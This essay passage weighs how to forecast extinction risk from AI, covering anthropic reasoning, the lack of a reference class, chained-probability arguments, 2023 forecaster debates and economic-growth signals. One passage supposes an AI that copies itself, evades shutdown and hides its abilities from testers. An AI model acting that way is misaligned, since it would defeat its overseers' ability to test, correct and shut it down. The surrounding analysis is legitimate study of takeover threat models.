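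Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no bias to correct. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has died of a heart attack is no evidence about the diet. But if the researcher picks ten young people who eat that way and all ten reach 100, that is good evidence for it. Our evidence is like the second case because it includes the fact that we survived.

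The two effects cancel in the supervolcano example. Suppose a planet has had one eruption in 11 periods, and its inhabitants survived it. The table compares a true chance of 1 in 2 with the observed frequency of 1 in 11.

| True chance of an eruption per period | Chance of surviving 11 periods | Chance of exactly one eruption, if the planet survives | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.14% | 38.6% | 0.05% |
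| 1 in 11 | 39.1% | 9.9% | 3.9% |

Among planets that survive, a single eruption is about four times as likely if the true chance is 1 in 2, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But survival itself is about 280 times as likely if the true chance is 1 in 11. Together, these favour 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1, so the observed frequency is still a good guide.

A defender of the anthropic shadow could say that survivors aren't entitled to count their own survival as evidence of low risk, since they could not have observed anything else. Thomas answers with Jill, an observer on Mars who studies Earth and is in no danger from its volcanoes. Jill could have observed an extinction on Earth, so nobody would object if she treated Earth's survival as evidence of low risk. Jack, on Earth, knows everything Jill knows about the eruptions. They differ only in who they know themselves to be,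 which is irrelevant to the risk from volcanoes.

This is persuasive, though it rests on a contested view about how to reason from one's own existence, as Thomas acknowledges. It also means that the failure of past doomsday predictions is some evidence about the risk of extinction. If 20 past alarms had each carried a 50% chance of extinction, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving them all, so the risks were almost certainly not that high. Survival is much weaker evidence for distinguishing between small risks, because humanity would have had an 82% chance of surviving 20 alarms if each had carried a 1% risk, and a 98% chance if each had carried a 0.1% risk.

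The anthropic shadow is the proposed bias in risk estimates that arises because we can only observe a history we survived. Whether or not it is real, it matters less to the AI debate than to geology. Thomas reworks a 2019 calculation based on our species' 200,000 years of survival. That record supports a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of 1 in 14,000. But it covers only natural risks, which were present throughout, and no AI more capable than people existed in that time. If a trial is a year spent alongside such an AI, there have been no trials, and Laplace's rule gives its starting value of one-half.

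### "An event like no other"

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that extinction from AI has no reference class. They call the difference from other forecasts a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are a very reliable guide to future ones. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data an insurer uses, which is good enough for insurance. Political events such as Greece leaving the eurozone are harder to classify, and extinction from AI is harder still. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

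A forecaster without a reference class can sometimes use a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of AI, so they regard the published probabilities as guesses. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower.

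A track record can't show whose guess to trust either. In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true chance of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. A judge would need about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling from their scores which forecaster is better, using a scoring rule that heavily punishes confident errors. With the Brier score, the judge would need about a trillion.

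Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using extinction forecasts, but not to forecasting as research. In their view, a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. They are more favourable to forecasts of AI's abilities and its effects on the labour market, where forecasters can build a track record and mistakes do less harm. So they would let policymakers use forecasts about jobs but not about extinction.

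A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that restrictions are unnecessary, yet the essay says that they probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but a government still has to take a view of the risk. If a precaution would prevent a catastrophe 1,000 times as bad as the precaution itself, it is worth taking when the risk is above 0.1%, and a government that rejects it is acting as if the risk is lower.

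Some of the sceptics in the 2023 debate also thought that policy didn't depend on agreeing on the probability. One, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Another, called Gus, regarded 1% as a high risk. This is a good answer to people who think that sceptics and worried experts can't agree on anything practical, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who suspect that even the superforecasters' 0.38% is a vast overestimate.

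Extrapolating from counts of small accidents to large ones is harder for AI than for asteroids, because a large asteroid obeys the same physics as a small one, whereas a very capable AI might behave differently from a weak one. For example, a worried participant called Ume said that if testers found that an AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, Ume's estimate of the risk would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that an AI able to do those things and hostile to people would have little reason to show its abilities to testers, so one that did show them would probably be safe. Most other participants read the same finding as a bad sign, but forecasters don't have this kind of disagreement about evidence from small asteroid craters.

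### Five steps to extinction, or to survival

Without data on loss of control, forecasters replace the base rate with a default, the outcome they expect unless something special happens. A worried participant called Teshi described how the two sides do this. Sceptics list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, which Teshi called "default-success" reasoning. Worried people list the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive and multiply those probabilities, which Teshi called "default-failure".

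A sceptic might divide the path to extinction into five steps: somebody builds AI far more capable than people, it acquires harmful goals, its developers fail to notice, it gains the means to kill everyone, and nobody stops it. A worried forecaster might divide the path to survival into five steps: researchers learn how to give AI safe goals, every developer uses the method, governments enforce it, no rogue group gets around it, and the protection lasts. Suppose each forecaster gives every step a 50% chance and treats the steps as independent.

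| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction requires five things to go wrong | 0.5⁵ | about 3% |
| Survival requires five things to go right | 1 − 0.5⁵ | about 97% |

Both forecasters give every step even odds. Their forecasts differ by 94 points only because they disagree about which outcome needs a chain of events. In a survey at the end of the 2023 project, three sceptics named the long chain as their main disagreement with the other side.

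The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. If the sceptic splits one step in two and gives each half 50%, the answer falls from 3% to 1.6%, though nothing about AI has changed. Each half should have had about 71%, so that together they still came to 50%. A chain also leaves out alternative routes. If each of the five things could go wrong in two independent ways, each with a 50% chance, each step would have a 75% chance and the total would be 24%.

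Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because all five steps depend on how capable AI becomes. Suppose AI is equally likely to improve very quickly or slowly, and each step has a 90% chance in the first case and a 10% chance in the second. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is about 30% (half of 0.9⁵, plus a negligible amount for the slow case). If the worried forecaster's steps also share a common cause, such as how well governments cooperate, the same calculation puts the chance of extinction at about 70%. The gap between the two forecasts then shrinks from 94 points to about 41 without any new evidence.

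Dependence between steps can also lower the risk. Many sceptics expected people to react to early harm and stop it from getting worse, in which case the first steps would make the later ones less likely. A sceptic called Kim saw a tension between means and motive, since a more powerful AI would have less need to exterminate anybody. A worried participant called Pascal pointed out that a more powerful AI would also find it easier.

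In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used conditional probabilities to reach a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI. Bates mainly argued that averages mislead when people's uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose each step in the five-step chain is either nearly certain (90%) or unlikely (10%), nobody knows which, and this time the steps don't share a cause. The average risk is 3%, but more than half of it comes from the one case in 32 where all five steps have a 90% chance and extinction is more likely than not. In most of the other cases the risk is below 1%. A forecaster who says 3% may therefore mean that the world is probably quite safe but has a small chance of being extremely dangerous.

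Blake and a worried participant called Wesley discussed the default in a video call. Wesley compared humanity to the driver of a car whose accelerator has stuck. The driver is still steering and hasn't crashed, but the car keeps getting faster, so predicting more of the same would be foolish. Blake accepted that the car might crash. But the years before 2100 are a very short part of humanity's long history, so Blake thought Wesley was predicting a crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1.

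Blake's objection works if the danger is spread evenly over time, but for most of that time there was no AI. The sceptics too expected the danger to be greatest in the first centuries of powerful AI. Their median chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable was 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century, and 20% over the eight centuries after that, which is only about 2.5% a century.

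Forecasts about jobs also rely on default assumptions. Many economists assume that displaced workers will eventually find other work, and an economist who assumed the opposite could build an equally gloomy chain of argument. But economists can check either assumption against what happened to weavers, farmhands and switchboard operators, and then against employment figures over the next few years. Wesley's car has had no earlier driver, so nobody can check assumptions about it this way.

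### Would an economic boom be a bad sign?

Rosenberg and colleagues asked all 22 participants in the 2023 debate how likely it was that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070. The median worried participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. The lowest forecast among the worried participants was 15% and the highest among the sceptics was 11.2%, so the two groups' answers didn't overlap. Participants who thought such growth more likely also tended to think an existential catastrophe more likely, with a correlation of 0.72.

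They then said how their estimates of an existential catastrophe would change if the growth happened.

| Effect of growth above 15% on the estimated risk | Worried participants | Sceptics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Lower | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| No change | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Most participants seem to have treated growth as a sign of what AI was like rather than as a cause of danger or safety. A worried participant called Stella reasoned that a world growing this fast would have found a way to control very powerful AI. Another, Xander, thought that a year of such growth would almost certainly mean that superintelligent AI existed and hadn't killed everyone that year, so Xander's estimate of the risk would fall. Others took the boom as evidence that more dangerous AI was coming. A sceptic called Hank suggested that a world sharing the same AI-made technology might be more vulnerable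 to disruption.

The correlation and the split are compatible. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures. In four, nobody builds very powerful AI. In three, people build it, control it and grow rich. In the other three, it escapes control and kills everyone, so the chance of extinction is 30%. If uncontrolled AI kills everyone before the boom, growth happens only in the three safe futures, and forecasters who see it can lower their estimate of the risk to zero. If it does so after some years of boom, growth happens in six futures, three of them fatal, and forecasters who see it should raise their estimate to 50%. Two people who disagree only about the timing will therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same growth figures. But both will have higher estimates of growth and of extinction than someone who thinks powerful AI is unlikely, which is enough to produce the correlation.

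The result comes from a small group, and the question was about growth, not employment. Nobody in the debate forecast the risk of extinction if AI caused mass unemployment. The same reasoning ought to apply, though, because mass unemployment would also show both that AI was very capable and that it hadn't yet escaped control. Smaller economic changes seem to affect people's forecasts even less. The median participant on each side would not change their estimate if they learned that American growth had averaged more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030.

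A larger economy might matter more directly by giving AI more resources. Pascal thought that an AI whose share of the economy had driven growth of 15% a year for 30 years would probably still need a lot of its resources to exterminate people, unless it had invented some radical new technology. After 30 years of 30% growth, it would fairly likely need less than 0.1% of them. These are one person's rough guesses, but they connect the two debates through economic growth, which economists know how to measure.

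### Using one class for jobs and another for catastrophe

A person can reasonably compare AI with past technologies when forecasting jobs and with rival species when forecasting catastrophe. Similarly, an insurer puts a house in one class for floods and another for burglary because different features of the house affect each risk.

Forecasts of unemployment and catastrophe should be consistent with each other because they describe the same world. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if AI turns out like past technologies, the chance of lasting mass unemployment by 2100 is 5% and the chance of catastrophe is zero. If it turns out like a more capable species, the chances are 80% and 25%. Someone who used past technologies to forecast unemployment and the species comparison to forecast catastrophe would get 5% and 25%. These forecasts are inconsistent, because the first is right only if the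 species comparison gets no weight and the second only if it gets full weight. Someone who gives it a 20% weight in both debates should forecast 20% for unemployment and 5% for catastrophe.

A forecaster can hold both of the original forecasts without contradiction in two ways. One is to give them different dates, with AI resembling electricity until 2035 and a rival species by 2100. The other is to expect disaster to come suddenly. If an AI inside a laboratory became dangerous before firms had used it to replace many workers, employment would look normal until the end. Stable labour statistics are almost no comfort to someone who expects this, but they should be more reassuring to someone who expects AI to spread through the economy for decades before it could threaten anyone.

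Hanson's opposite combination, of collapsing wages and little risk of extermination, is consistent too. But the belief that a long tail of important tasks will go on needing people favours the calm forecast in both debates, because those tasks would protect both wages and human control. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked sceptics why AI that outperforms people at most kinds of thinking by 2100 wouldn't dominate the world for centuries, several said they expected such a tail, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also expected physical skills to lag behind mental ones. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop such AI but not use it widely, perhaps because of its cost, compared with 4% for the median worried participant. A forecaster who stops believing in the long tail because of what happens to jobs also loses one of the main reasons for expecting AI to stay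 under human control.
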